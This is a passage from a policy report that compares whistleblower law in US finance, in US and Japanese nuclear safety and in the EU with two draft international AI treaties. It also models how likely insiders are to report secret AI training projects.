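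People who want to claim an award can submit a tip anonymously if a lawyer represents them. They must reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays, but their employer may never learn it. The statute also prohibits the SEC from disclosing information that "could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower", with exceptions for matters such as court proceedings and criminal investigations. That wording would cover not only a name but also a document that only six people had seen, since disclosing it could identify the source. The MIRI draft's duty to protect identities may not cover such a document.

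The SEC may give a whistleblower's information to a foreign regulator if it thinks this necessary, and the regulator must keep to whatever assurances of confidentiality the SEC considers appropriate. The CTB, by contrast, would have to share such information with the United States and China.

### The ban on buying silence

The SEC (2011) adopted rules to carry out section 922. One of them, Rule 21F-17, prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

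In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could be fired for discussing the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no one the statement had silenced, but it treated the threat itself as a violation. Penalties have since grown, and in 2024 a J.P. Morgan subsidiary paid $18 million over agreements with its clients.

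The rule also applies to private companies, so it is one of the few parts of finance law that most AI laboratories already have to obey. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up any whistleblower award and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies safeguarded the right to make protected disclosures.

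The MIRI draft would cancel secrecy agreements that limit a protected disclosure, but an employee who doesn't know this may obey one anyway. A rule like the SEC's would let a regulator punish the company for writing the agreement, before anyone had to risk breaking it.

### What the SEC's program pays

The SEC gave 65 awards totalling more than $158 million in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). The average was about $2.4 million, slightly more than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI. Averages are misleading here because a few awards are very large, such as the $279 million one whistleblower received in 2023.

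| Fiscal year | People awarded | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | Over $255 million |
| 2025 | 48 | Over $60 million |
| 2026 | 65 | Over $158 million |

The 2024 figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Most claims fail. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC denied awards to 275 people, and only about one in seven of those who got a final decision received an award. Smoak, writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, thinks the agency has become less generous since its years of very large awards but still strongly supports the program.

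The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. The CTB could expect something similar, which would be harder to manage if it accepted fully anonymous reports, because it could not easily tell that thousands of them came from one person. The SEC can at least bar people from the program after three frivolous award claims, and it barred five in 2025.

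Most tips came from within the United States. Among foreign countries, Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China produced the most, though the SEC's report gives no number for any of them. China's place on the list is encouraging for the AI drafts because it suggests that some people there will report to an American agency even without a treaty to protect them.

### How the recipient decided Paul Somers's case

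Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, which owns data centers. He reported possible securities violations to senior management, and the company fired him, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. He had not told the SEC. He had missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he sued under Dodd-Frank, which allows up to six years and awards double the lost pay.

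Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a violation "to the Commission". But its ban on retaliation also mentions disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, which include warnings to a supervisor. Somers argued that the ban therefore covered him, and a federal appeals court agreed.

In February 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It called the definition "unambiguous" and "unequivocal", as quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision* (2018). The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) explains that the ban protects people only if they have reported to the SEC. Someone who tells only a manager is not protected, but someone who also tells the SEC is, even if the employer knows only about the conversation with the manager. The SEC's rules also require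 the information in writing, so a telephone call would not be enough.

Miotti's definition of a whistleblower also specifies who must receive the report, so a court that followed the reasoning in *Digital Realty* would not protect an engineer who had told only a manager about a forbidden training run. Somers could have used Sarbanes-Oxley if he had filed in time, but the engineer would have another law to rely on only if the state had passed one.

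Both AI drafts require a report to an official recipient, which would leave many people unprotected. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, 15 of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside their own organization. The sample is small and consists of well-known cases in which the report eventually succeeded, but the finding fits the expectation that employees will talk to someone they know before they write to a government.

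The SEC's rules partly make up for this. If a person reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats them, for the purpose of an award, as if they had come to it on the day they reported internally. That removes one reason to bypass the employer, but it doesn't protect the person's job in the meantime. A treaty could do better by protecting people as soon as they report internally.

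### Awards for foreigners, but no protection abroad

The SEC can give an award to "any individual", whatever their nationality. In 2014 it awarded more than $30 million to someone living abroad. According to its 2025 report, awards may be larger when part of a violation took place in another country, because investigators struggle to get such evidence without a whistleblower. However, the rules exclude people who work for a foreign government or its agencies, so an engineer at a Chinese state laboratory could not expect a payment.

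The leading case on protection from retaliation is *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG* (2014). Liu, who lived in Taiwan, was a compliance officer for a Chinese subsidiary of the German company Siemens. He told his superiors he suspected employees of paying bribes connected with sales of medical equipment in China and North Korea. Siemens dismissed him, and he later reported to the SEC. He sued in New York under Dodd-Frank.

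The appeals court applied the American presumption that a statute covers only events in the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and it found no such indication. Liu, his employer and the alleged bribery were all abroad. The only connection to the United States was that Siemens had securities listed on the New York Stock Exchange, which the court did not consider enough for the statute to apply.

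American citizens who work abroad can fall outside the whistleblower protections in section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Christopher Garvey, an American lawyer at Morgan Stanley in Hong Kong, said the bank had forced him out for raising concerns about possible violations of American law. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington held that section 806 did not apply to his job in Hong Kong.

A foreign whistleblower can therefore receive millions from the SEC and still have no American remedy for losing their job. A treaty would have its greatest advantage over a national law in such cases. The MIRI draft would require China to prohibit retaliation in China, so a person in Liu's position would not need to persuade a judge in New York that American law applies there. This protection would work only if China passed such a law and its courts applied it.

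### The European Union's rule on market abuse

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since July 2016, covers insider dealing and market manipulation. Article 32 requires national regulators to set up secure channels for reports of actual or potential breaches, and financial firms to have internal reporting procedures. Member states must protect employees who report breaches from retaliation and keep personal data confidential. They may also pay rewards for new information that leads to a sanction, if the person had no existing duty to report it.

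The article resembles a treaty clause because it sets a goal and leaves most of the details to states. It calls only for appropriate protection, almost the same phrase as in the Miotti draft. The EU later added the details in its 2019 Whistleblower Directive. Governments that could agree only on a vague clause at first might add a more precise one later, though the EU already had a legislature and a court to help it do so.

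### What a treaty could borrow

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank | Miotti draft | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Employees of public companies and of their contractors | Any individual for awards, employees for retaliation claims | Any individual | Anyone with material information, plus relatives and close associates |
| Content | Listed frauds and breaches of SEC rules | Possible breaches of securities law | "Unlawful or dangerous" development | Violations, planned violations and extinction risks |
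| Recipient | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors, internal investigators | The SEC | The state where the work takes place, or a trusted international agency | The coalition or any Party |
| Remedy | Labor Department complaint, then a court | Direct lawsuit, double lost pay | Left to each state | Retaliation banned, but no claim the whistleblower can start |
| Reward | None | 10 to 30 percent of money collected | None | None |

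The AI drafts protect more people and more kinds of disclosure, while the finance statutes offer much stronger remedies. The right to sue would be the easiest of these to borrow. A treaty could require each Party to let dismissed employees sue in a national court, apply the "contributing factor" test and allow several years to file. None of this depends on anything specific to finance. The longer filing period matters because someone who has just lost a job, and perhaps a visa, can easily miss a 180-day deadline.

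A Party could also let its AI regulator act against retaliation directly, so that the employee does not have to pay for the case. The SEC first did this in 2014, when the investment firm Paradigm Capital Management paid $2.2 million to settle charges, including that it had stripped its head trader of his duties after he reported to the agency. But neither a lawsuit nor a regulator would help much against a secret project that the government itself had ordered.

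Lawyers have also spent decades defining financial offences. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is at least as clear as most definitions of fraud, so reports of oversized training runs could be handled much like reports of financial offences. This would not work for reports of prohibited research, because deciding whether research is prohibited requires judgment rather than comparison with a number.

The SEC's powers would be harder to reproduce. It can investigate based on a tip, demand documents and take a company to court without the company's consent. The CTB could not even inspect a site if the United States or China objected.

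The SEC funds all its whistleblower awards from sanctions, so they cost taxpayers nothing. It announced that it had obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal year 2026 (SEC, 2026). Neither AI draft gives an international body the power to fine anyone, so if an AI treaty offered rewards, the Parties would have to find another source of funds. One possible source is confiscated hardware. The 2,000 chips in the earlier example were worth about $62 million, so a 10 percent award would be roughly $6 million. A government might agree to this for chips that a company had hidden from it, but it would be unlikely to agree if it had hidden the chips itself.

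## How does whistleblower law in nuclear safety compare?

American nuclear workers can report a safety problem, even before it hurts anyone, to a regulator that licenses their employer and keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Neither AI draft would give an international body similar power over employers. But the American regulator seems to prove retaliation only rarely. Workers elsewhere depend on their own country's law, because the main nuclear safety treaty doesn't protect people who report problems.

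### What section 211 protects

Congress first protected nuclear whistleblowers in 1978. The law is now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, and OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)* reproduces the text. Section 211 covers employees of companies that hold or have applied for a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power, and of those companies' contractors. It also covers many contractors at the Energy Department's nuclear sites, but not the navy's reactor program.

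These employees can safely:

- tell their employer about an alleged violation of the main nuclear statutes
- refuse to take part in something those statutes forbid, after telling the employer why it is unlawful
- testify before Congress, or in a federal or state proceeding, about those statutes or a proposed change to them
- start a proceeding to enforce the statutes, or help with one

The NRC's rule on retaliation, 10 CFR 50.7, also protects people who give information to the NRC, even if no formal proceeding follows. Neither the statute nor the rule lists the press as a recipient of protected disclosures.

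In 1992, Congress extended the nuclear law's protection to workers who report concerns to their employer, after courts had disagreed about whether the law covered them. A construction company had fired a quality-control inspector who filed internal reports about defects at a Texas nuclear plant. In *Brown & Root v. Donovan* (1984), a federal appeals court ruled against him because he had not contacted a government body. Paul Somers lost his Dodd-Frank case for a similar reason in 2018, and an AI engineer who told only a manager could lose under either AI draft.

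The AI drafts include no equivalent right to refuse. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to restart a training run that has already reached the legal limit. Under a rule like section 211, the engineer could explain that the run is illegal and decline, and the company could not lawfully fire them for it. The MIRI draft protects only people who provide information, so the company could claim it fired the engineer for disobedience rather than for any report. A right to refuse may not stop the run, since a colleague can usually restart it, but it lets people safely avoid taking part.

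Nuclear workers can be protected for reporting a safety problem without predicting a disaster. In *American Nuclear Resources v. Department of Labor* (1998), a federal appeals court required only that the worker's acts "implicate safety definitively and specifically". A report that someone skipped a valve test should meet that standard, however unlikely an accident might be, but general unease would not. California's SB 53, by contrast, protects reports about lawful conduct only if they concern a catastrophic risk. Nuclear law does not need such a threshold because the NRC's technical requirements are so detailed that most real safety problems are also possible violations.

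Section 211 does not protect employees who deliberately cause a violation without direction from their employer. A technician who damaged a pump to report it would lose protection, while one who skipped a test on a supervisor's orders would keep it. This distinction would help with the MIRI draft, which leaves the position of participants unclear. A researcher who had worked on a prohibited method because managers assigned it could then report the project without losing the job, but might still face prosecution, because section 211 deals with employment and gives no immunity from criminal charges.

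Since 2005 the statute has also listed the NRC and the Energy Department as employers, but in *Peck v. Department of Labor* (2021) a federal appeals court still rejected an NRC employee's claim against the agency, because Congress had not clearly given up the government's immunity from such claims. A state that joined the MIRI treaty could make the same argument against claims by its own officials, since the draft lists officials among the people it protects but doesn't mention immunity.

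### From a complaint to a court

A worker has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which must tell the NRC about the complaint. The statute gives the department 30 days to investigate and 90 days to order a remedy or reject the complaint, though cases often take far longer.

Nuclear whistleblower law uses the same standards of proof that Sarbanes-Oxley and SB 53 later adopted. Suppose a plant fires a technician two weeks after she reports a skipped valve test, and managers say she was often late. The timing would help her show that the report was a "contributing factor" in her firing. The plant would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway, such as records showing that it had fired other technicians who were late as often. If it had only given those technicians warnings, it would probably lose.

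A worker who wins gets their job back with lost pay, and can also receive compensation and legal costs. If the department hasn't made a final decision after a year, the worker can start the case again in federal court, unless they caused the delay in bad faith.

Walter Tamosaitis, an engineering manager for the contractor URS, used this route. He worked at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State where the Energy Department is building a plant to treat radioactive waste. In July 2010 he submitted a list of technical concerns, and URS removed him from the project the next day. He complained to the Labor Department, waited a year and sued. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that he was entitled to a jury, and in 2015 URS settled for $4.1 million. URS denied retaliating, and because of the settlement no jury decided whether it had.

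Section 211 also separates the safety problem from the employment dispute. The NRC and the Energy Department may not delay action on a serious hazard because a retaliation case is pending. If the worker loses that case, the agencies may not treat the loss as evidence that the hazard isn't real. An AI treaty would benefit from the same provision, because a company might prove that it had good reasons to fire an engineer who was nevertheless right about a secret training run.

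### What the regulator can do

The Labor Department can get a worker's job back, while the NRC can punish the employer. The NRC's rule prohibits discrimination, including "discharge and other actions that relate to compensation", as quoted by NRC staff in an enforcement case. The NRC can fine a company, suspend or revoke its license, or bar individual managers from nuclear work. NRC (2007) amended the rules to make clear that it could also fine contractors. Employers can still dismiss workers who have reported concerns, since the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) expressly allows discipline "for legitimate reasons".

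Companies also can't use employment or settlement agreements to keep people from giving the NRC information. An equivalent rule for the transport of radioactive material, reproduced in FindLaw's *Employee protection*, forbids any agreement that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" them from doing so.

People bring concerns to the NRC through its allegation program. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 defines an allegation as an unproven claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in an NRC-regulated activity, so an inadequate procedure alone can be enough for the NRC to look into a report. Companies also use the program, and in 2024 they submitted 48 percent of the concerns about deliberate or careless rule-breaking.

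If someone alleges retaliation, NRC staff first check whether the facts suggest that the person raised a concern, that the employer took action against them, that the people responsible knew about the concern, and that the concern was at least part of the reason for the action. The NRC can then offer mediation before it investigates. If the two sides settle, the NRC closes the matter without investigating. A settlement can spare the worker a long case, but it also lets the employer avoid a public finding.

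The NRC also tries to find out whether workers are afraid to speak up. Under a 1996 policy, which NRC's *Commission Policy Statements* still listed in August 2026, it expects companies to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", where employees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The policy is not binding in the way a regulation is, but NRC inspectors can examine how a company treats its staff.

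They did so at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, where allegations from people on site rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. An NRC team interviewed about 75 people in the department that operates the reactors and concluded that senior managers' behavior had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns with their superiors. Yet the NRC substantiated none of the six retaliation complaints it received about the plant that year. It could identify a climate of fear from the interviews without proving why a manager had acted against a particular person. A follow-up inspection in March 2025 found no new problems.

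### How often the NRC proves retaliation

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, compared with 268 the year before. A specialist agency can manage that number, which is far smaller than the SEC's roughly 27,000 tips. Over the previous five years, the NRC substantiated about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and 47 percent of concerns about other uses of nuclear material. An AI inspectorate should therefore expect many reports to go unconfirmed, even those from trained staff.

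Retaliation complaints were the largest category. Of those concerning reactors, 41 percent passed the four-part check. By April 30, 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation complaints it received in 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. It had closed 26 percent of the complaints that passed the check, and in most of those cases the worker had withdrawn. The figures do not show why. Workers may have found another job, lost faith in the process or been frightened.

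The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report* records 23 new retaliation investigations in fiscal year 2025, up from 11 in 2021. It also lists 25 closed investigations but does not give the number in which the NRC found retaliation.

The NRC's fines are small. In 2025 it proposed $203,400 in penalties for violations of all kinds, none against a reactor operator, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). The total for 2024 was $188,000, according to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report*. Penalties of this size would hardly affect a large AI company, but losing a license would.

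One of the NRC's most prominent retaliation cases also failed. In August 2020, NRC (2020) announced a fine of $606,942 against the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, and banned a senior executive from licensed nuclear work for five years. NRC staff had concluded that TVA retaliated against two former employees who had complained that colleagues were afraid to raise safety issues.

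TVA challenged the decision, and NRC's *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021) describes the outcome. The staff first withdrew their findings of deliberate misconduct on three of the four violations and the related actions against two individuals. In November 2021, the NRC's licensing board ruled for TVA on three violations and part of the fourth. Five days later, the staff withdrew the whole case, including the fine.

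The TVA case is therefore not an example of proven retaliation, but it suggests that a regulator with some independence will accuse a company its own government owns, as someone would have to do under the AI drafts. However, the NRC could not sustain its accusation even though it was acting under a detailed national statute against a known employer.

### The informant at Tokyo Electric

Japan gave nuclear workers a right to report violations to the government in December 1999, after an accident at a uranium processing plant in Tokaimura. On July 3, 2000, Kei Sugaoka, a former General Electric inspector who later identified himself publicly, wrote to the ministry then responsible for nuclear safety. He said he had been made to sign a report on a 1989 inspection at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, according to the official timeline in the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について*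 (2002). The report had left out cracks in six places on the steam dryer, which removes water from the steam before it reaches the turbine.

The next day the ministry telephoned the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and asked it to check, as TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* confirms. An official inspection that September found nothing, according to The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002). Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement* reports that some sources claim TEPCO had by then destroyed inspection records and repaired the equipment. The MIRI draft's clarification procedure carries the same risk of evidence being removed.

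On December 25, 2000, the ministry sent TEPCO a written request for more information. According to unnamed sources cited by The Japan Times, officials enclosed documents that included Sugaoka's signature and records of conversations that named him. The sources said this broke the government's policy on protecting informants. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, from a group that campaigns against nuclear power, also says the ministry leaked his name. TEPCO's chronology lists the request but does not mention a name.

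According to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission timeline, the informant said in August 2000 that he did not want officials to disclose his identity, but in a second report on November 13 he said they could reveal it to "those concerned". The ministry sent the documents six weeks later, and it had his permission to reveal his name to TEPCO only if he meant to include the company and not just officials. The evidence that the ministry passed on his name is fairly good, though it rests largely on anonymous sources. It is less clear whether doing so betrayed his confidence.

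In either case, almost 26 months passed between the first letter and August 29, 2002, when the agency that had taken over the file in January 2001 made the affair public. The agency later said that it had needed time to protect the informant and had been unsure whether it had the right to investigate, according to Nuke Info Tokyo. GE had told TEPCO about 24 more suspicious cases in May 2002, and there were 29 cases by the time the agency published. TEPCO's chairman and president announced their resignations within days. The agency's preliminary findings were that 6 of the 29 cases might have involved failures to meet technical requirements and that 14 raised no problem.

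Japan changed its law after this and several other corporate scandals. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 2004, in force since April 2006, protects workers in every industry who report certain offences, including breaches of nuclear safety law. Since 2022, people who handle reports inside a company have risked a criminal fine for leaking a whistleblower's identity. Under a further amendment, in force since December 1, 2026, courts must presume retaliation if an employer dismisses or disciplines someone within a year of a report, and employers who retaliate in these ways can face criminal penalties.

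The nuclear regulator's rules now address what reportedly happened to Sugaoka. *原子力施設安全情報申告制度運用要領等の改正について* (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2018) describes changes under which officials who leak an informant's details without good reason face discipline. Before officials disclose anything that could identify the informant, they must explain the reason, what they will disclose and what harm could follow. Vague permission to tell "those concerned" should no longer be enough. The MIRI draft could adopt this rule for the Coalition Technical Body if it also exempted whistleblowers' identities from the body's information-sharing duty.

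### What the nuclear safety treaties require

Sugaoka lived in the United States and reported a plant in Japan. Section 211 would probably not have protected him, because it covers reports about violations of American nuclear law.

No nuclear safety treaty would have provided the missing whistleblower protection. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, has more than 90 Parties, including the United States, China and Japan. It requires each Party to have a regulator, a licensing system and inspections for civilian nuclear power plants on land. Under Article 19, license holders must tell the regulator about incidents that are significant for safety. The convention does not protect an employee who reports what the license holder left out. Governments review one another's safety reports every three years, but a dismissed worker cannot bring a case under the convention.

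The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, is even less useful to an individual. It requires governments to tell other countries about accidents that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. It does not cover people who report a problem before an accident.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards come closer to protecting whistleblowers. Its 2016 requirements on leadership and management (GSR Part 2) call on managers to support the reporting of technical and human problems, acknowledge reports promptly and tell people what they did in response. The requirements do not oblige states to make retaliation unlawful. The standards bind states only for work that the agency assists, although many national regulators base their own rules on them.

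Protection for nuclear workers therefore comes from national law or, in the European Union, from the Whistleblower Directive, which lists nuclear safety among the fields it covers. A treaty that required states to protect whistleblowers, as the MIRI draft would, would go well beyond what governments have accepted for nuclear power. They have not added such a duty there even though they have had decades to do so and a serious accident in one country can contaminate its neighbors. This makes it less likely that they would readily accept one for AI.

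### How much would carry over to AI?

The link between licensing and reporting is probably the most useful thing to borrow from nuclear safety law. If an engineer thinks a company's tests for biological weapons risks are too weak, the MIRI draft would probably not protect a report about that alone. But if a national license required adequate tests, the engineer could report that the tests fell short. The Miotti draft would make this fairly easy, because each state could turn the safeguards it requires into detailed license conditions.

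Writing the conditions for AI would be much harder than it was for reactors. Engineers have decades of experience with pumps, welds and cooling systems and know many of the ways they fail. AI regulators could write similarly precise rules on chip records, access to model weights and reporting of training runs, but not yet on whether a new model will deceive its developers. A rule that fitted one generation of models might also be useless for the next. The nuclear approach would work best for the parts of AI development that inspectors can count or look up.

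Licensing would also let the regulator revoke the license of an employer that retaliates. The MIRI draft already requires approval for medium-sized training runs, so the Parties could make approval depend partly on how a company treats its staff. Being denied approval would affect a company more than a small fine, but it would have no effect on a government project that had never asked for approval.

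Even the NRC is not guaranteed access. In March 2026, the agency announced that it had approved a leaner inspection program for reactors (NRC, 2026). Staff had earlier recommended changes that could cut annual direct inspection hours by 38 percent, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). With fewer inspections, reports from workers would matter more, but the agency might have fewer people to check them.

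A 2025 executive order also required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* shows that the revision affects the part containing 10 CFR 50.7. The NRC cannot repeal section 211 this way, because only Congress can change a statute. The drafters of an AI treaty should likewise put the essential protections in the treaty itself, where an agency under political pressure could not remove them.

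The table compares the two proposals with American law on finance and nuclear safety.

| | Miotti draft | MIRI draft | Finance | Nuclear safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal | Proposal | In force | In force |
| Person | Any individual | Anyone with material information, plus relatives and close associates | Any individual for awards, mainly employees for retaliation claims | Employees of license holders, applicants and their contractors, and of some government contractors |
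| Content | "Unlawful or dangerous" development | Actual, attempted or planned violations, and extinction risks | Fraud and breaches of securities rules | Possible violations of nuclear safety law; refusing unlawful work is also protected |
| Recipient | The state where the work takes place, or a trusted international agency | The coalition or any Party | The SEC; under Sarbanes-Oxley also other federal agencies, Congress and managers | The employer, the NRC, Congress or an official proceeding |
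| Remedy | Left to each state | Retaliation banned, but no claim the whistleblower can start | Job back, lost pay (doubled under Dodd-Frank), lawsuit | Job back, lost pay, compensation, lawsuit if there is no decision after a year |
| Reward | None | None | 10 to 30 percent of money collected, under Dodd-Frank | None |
| Protection abroad | Depends on each Party's law | Every Party must ban retaliation and offer asylum | Foreigners can receive awards, but people employed abroad usually have no retaliation claim | Probably none for reports about foreign plants |

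## Would protected reporting reveal violations?

Protected reporting would probably reveal some large violations that last for months, but nobody knows what share. It would be much less reliable against a small team chosen for its loyalty, and AI that does its own research could leave even fewer people who could speak up. No AI treaty is in force, so the best evidence comes from whistleblowing on fraud and other wrongdoing, mostly in the United States.

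### Who would know about a violation?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* matches three types of violation by large projects to the staff who would have evidence of them.

| Violation | People likely to have evidence |
|---|---|
| A false declaration about how a company trained or used a model | Researchers and engineers on the project; officials and managers who ordered the violation; specialists who fooled the monitoring equipment |
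| Secret work on chips that inspectors know about | Researchers and engineers on the secret work, or on a legal project altered to hide it; officials and managers; specialists who fooled the monitoring equipment; staff who run the computing cluster |
| A hidden data center | Researchers and engineers; officials and managers; specialists who diverted chips; construction, maintenance and security workers; suppliers of chips and energy; finance, procurement and legal staff |

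A hidden data center has the most potential witnesses, and extra efforts to conceal it can add more. For example, a government that built one underwater to escape satellites might need help from one of the few companies that have done this before. But many of these witnesses would see only an invoice or a rack of servers and might not realize that anything was illegal.

OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 on its Gemini models. Those companies had no reason to keep their teams small, so a secret project could manage with far fewer people. Scher and colleagues cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. The specialists who could defeat monitoring hardware are also scarce. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United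 States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, so inspectors could perhaps offer most of the leading ones a chance to report.

The table omits small research projects, which may have no witnesses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Under the MIRI draft, a researcher could own that many chips without monitoring. Testing an idea at full scale takes far more hardware, and other people would probably notice at that stage.

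Experts differ on how well whistleblower programs would work. Baker and colleagues call them ready to implement but of "unclear effectiveness", because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Scher and Thiergart were more confident in 2024, calling such programs "likely to be effective" and possible to set up within a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the best ways to find secret projects. None of these judgments is based on a measured detection rate, and they can all be right, since the best available method may still miss most violations.

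### Thirty people who spoke up

Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, who also led the work behind the table above, studied past whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker recorded 58 pieces of information about each case, including the whistleblower's motive, who received the report and any retaliation. They give a range or a minimum where some cases were unclear.

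| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organization at fault | At least 90% |
| Knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Made their first report outside the organization | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organization | At least 83% |

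Some of these findings are encouraging for a treaty. A fifth of the cases came from the intelligence industry, so official secrecy does not always stop people from reporting. Most whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. More worryingly, nearly all of them understood its general nature, which suggests that people who see only one piece of a project seldom report it. At least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on their report, so a body that receives reports has good reason to show that it acts on them.

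Beri and Baker attribute the low rate of anonymity mostly to their choice of cases, since a person who stays anonymous is less likely to become famous. They also think stress kept some people from planning carefully. They still recommend anonymous channels.

The sample is also small, about 73 percent American, and limited to reports that eventually succeeded. The most serious problem for a treaty is that the sample includes only people who reported wrongdoing. Estimating how many violations reporting would reveal also requires knowing how many people knew of wrongdoing and stayed silent. Beri and Baker looked for information about silent colleagues, but it was too patchy to publish.

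### What larger studies of fraud add

For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveyed its members about 2,402 fraud cases they had worked on, from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees provided 55 percent of the tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds. Customers and suppliers provided about a third of the tips, which supports the treaty drafters' decision to protect people outside the company.

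These were frauds against the employer, however, and an employer usually wants to know who is stealing from it, whereas a company or government that breaks an AI treaty wants to hide the violation. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds at large American companies, where senior managers are more likely to be involved. Employees were an important source there too, though most of the frauds came to light in other ways. Employees revealed 19 percent, compared with 14 percent for the media, 14 percent for the auditors and 6 percent for the SEC. Neither study includes frauds that nobody discovered.

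Reports may also come too late to stop a violation. The typical fraud in ACFE's survey lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, while the 2,000-chip training run in the earlier example would last 19 days. A report that arrives months later could still lead inspectors to the model, but it could not prevent the training. Reporting should therefore work better against hidden data centers and long research programs than against short training runs.

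### How the number of insiders matters

A simple calculation shows why the size of a secret project matters so much. The figures are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that each insider has a 1 percent chance of reporting and decides independently of the others. If there are *n* insiders, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.99^*n*

With 200 insiders the chance is about 87 percent, and with 20 it is about 18 percent.

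Nobody knows whether 1 percent is realistic. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar model, which also assumes independence, to estimate how often people leak secrets. It inferred rates from three exposed scandals, including the PRISM surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed, and they ranged from about 4 in a million to 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year. Even at the highest rate, the chance that any of 200 insiders would leak within a year is only about 5 percent.

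Grimes meant these as minimum figures. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency as insiders. This lowers the estimated rate per person, because far fewer probably knew about the program. But he could use only secrets that came out, which raises the estimate. A treaty that offered protection and a confidential recipient for reports should make people more willing to speak. So 1 percent is possible, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

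The independence assumption is probably the weaker part of the calculation. Managers of a secret project would pick staff for their loyalty and tell each person as little as possible. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 200 insiders, each with a 1% chance | 87% |
| 20 insiders, each with a 1% chance | 18% |
| 200 staff, but only 10 know enough to recognize the violation | 10% |
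| 200 insiders, with an even chance that managers have found a team in which nobody will report; otherwise each has a 2% chance | 49% |

In the last row, the average chance per person is still 1 percent, but the chance of a report falls from 87 to 49 percent because team members tend to be loyal or disloyal together. Shared fear has the same effect. If the government jails one informant's family, all 200 people become less likely to speak. People may also stay silent because they expect someone else to report.

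Regular private visits to inspectors would make it safer for staff to speak, but staff still could not report what managers had hidden from them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no prohibited research is under way. Having to sign would give employees a reason to ask questions, though the paper concedes that the measure would not work against a highly competent violator.

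Secrecy should also slow the violator's project, because a government that trusts only 20 people has to do without the other 180. Scher and colleagues hope that the possibility of a report will deter some governments from cheating. Deterrence would be a success for the program, but it would be hard to measure because it would produce no reports.

### If AI does the research

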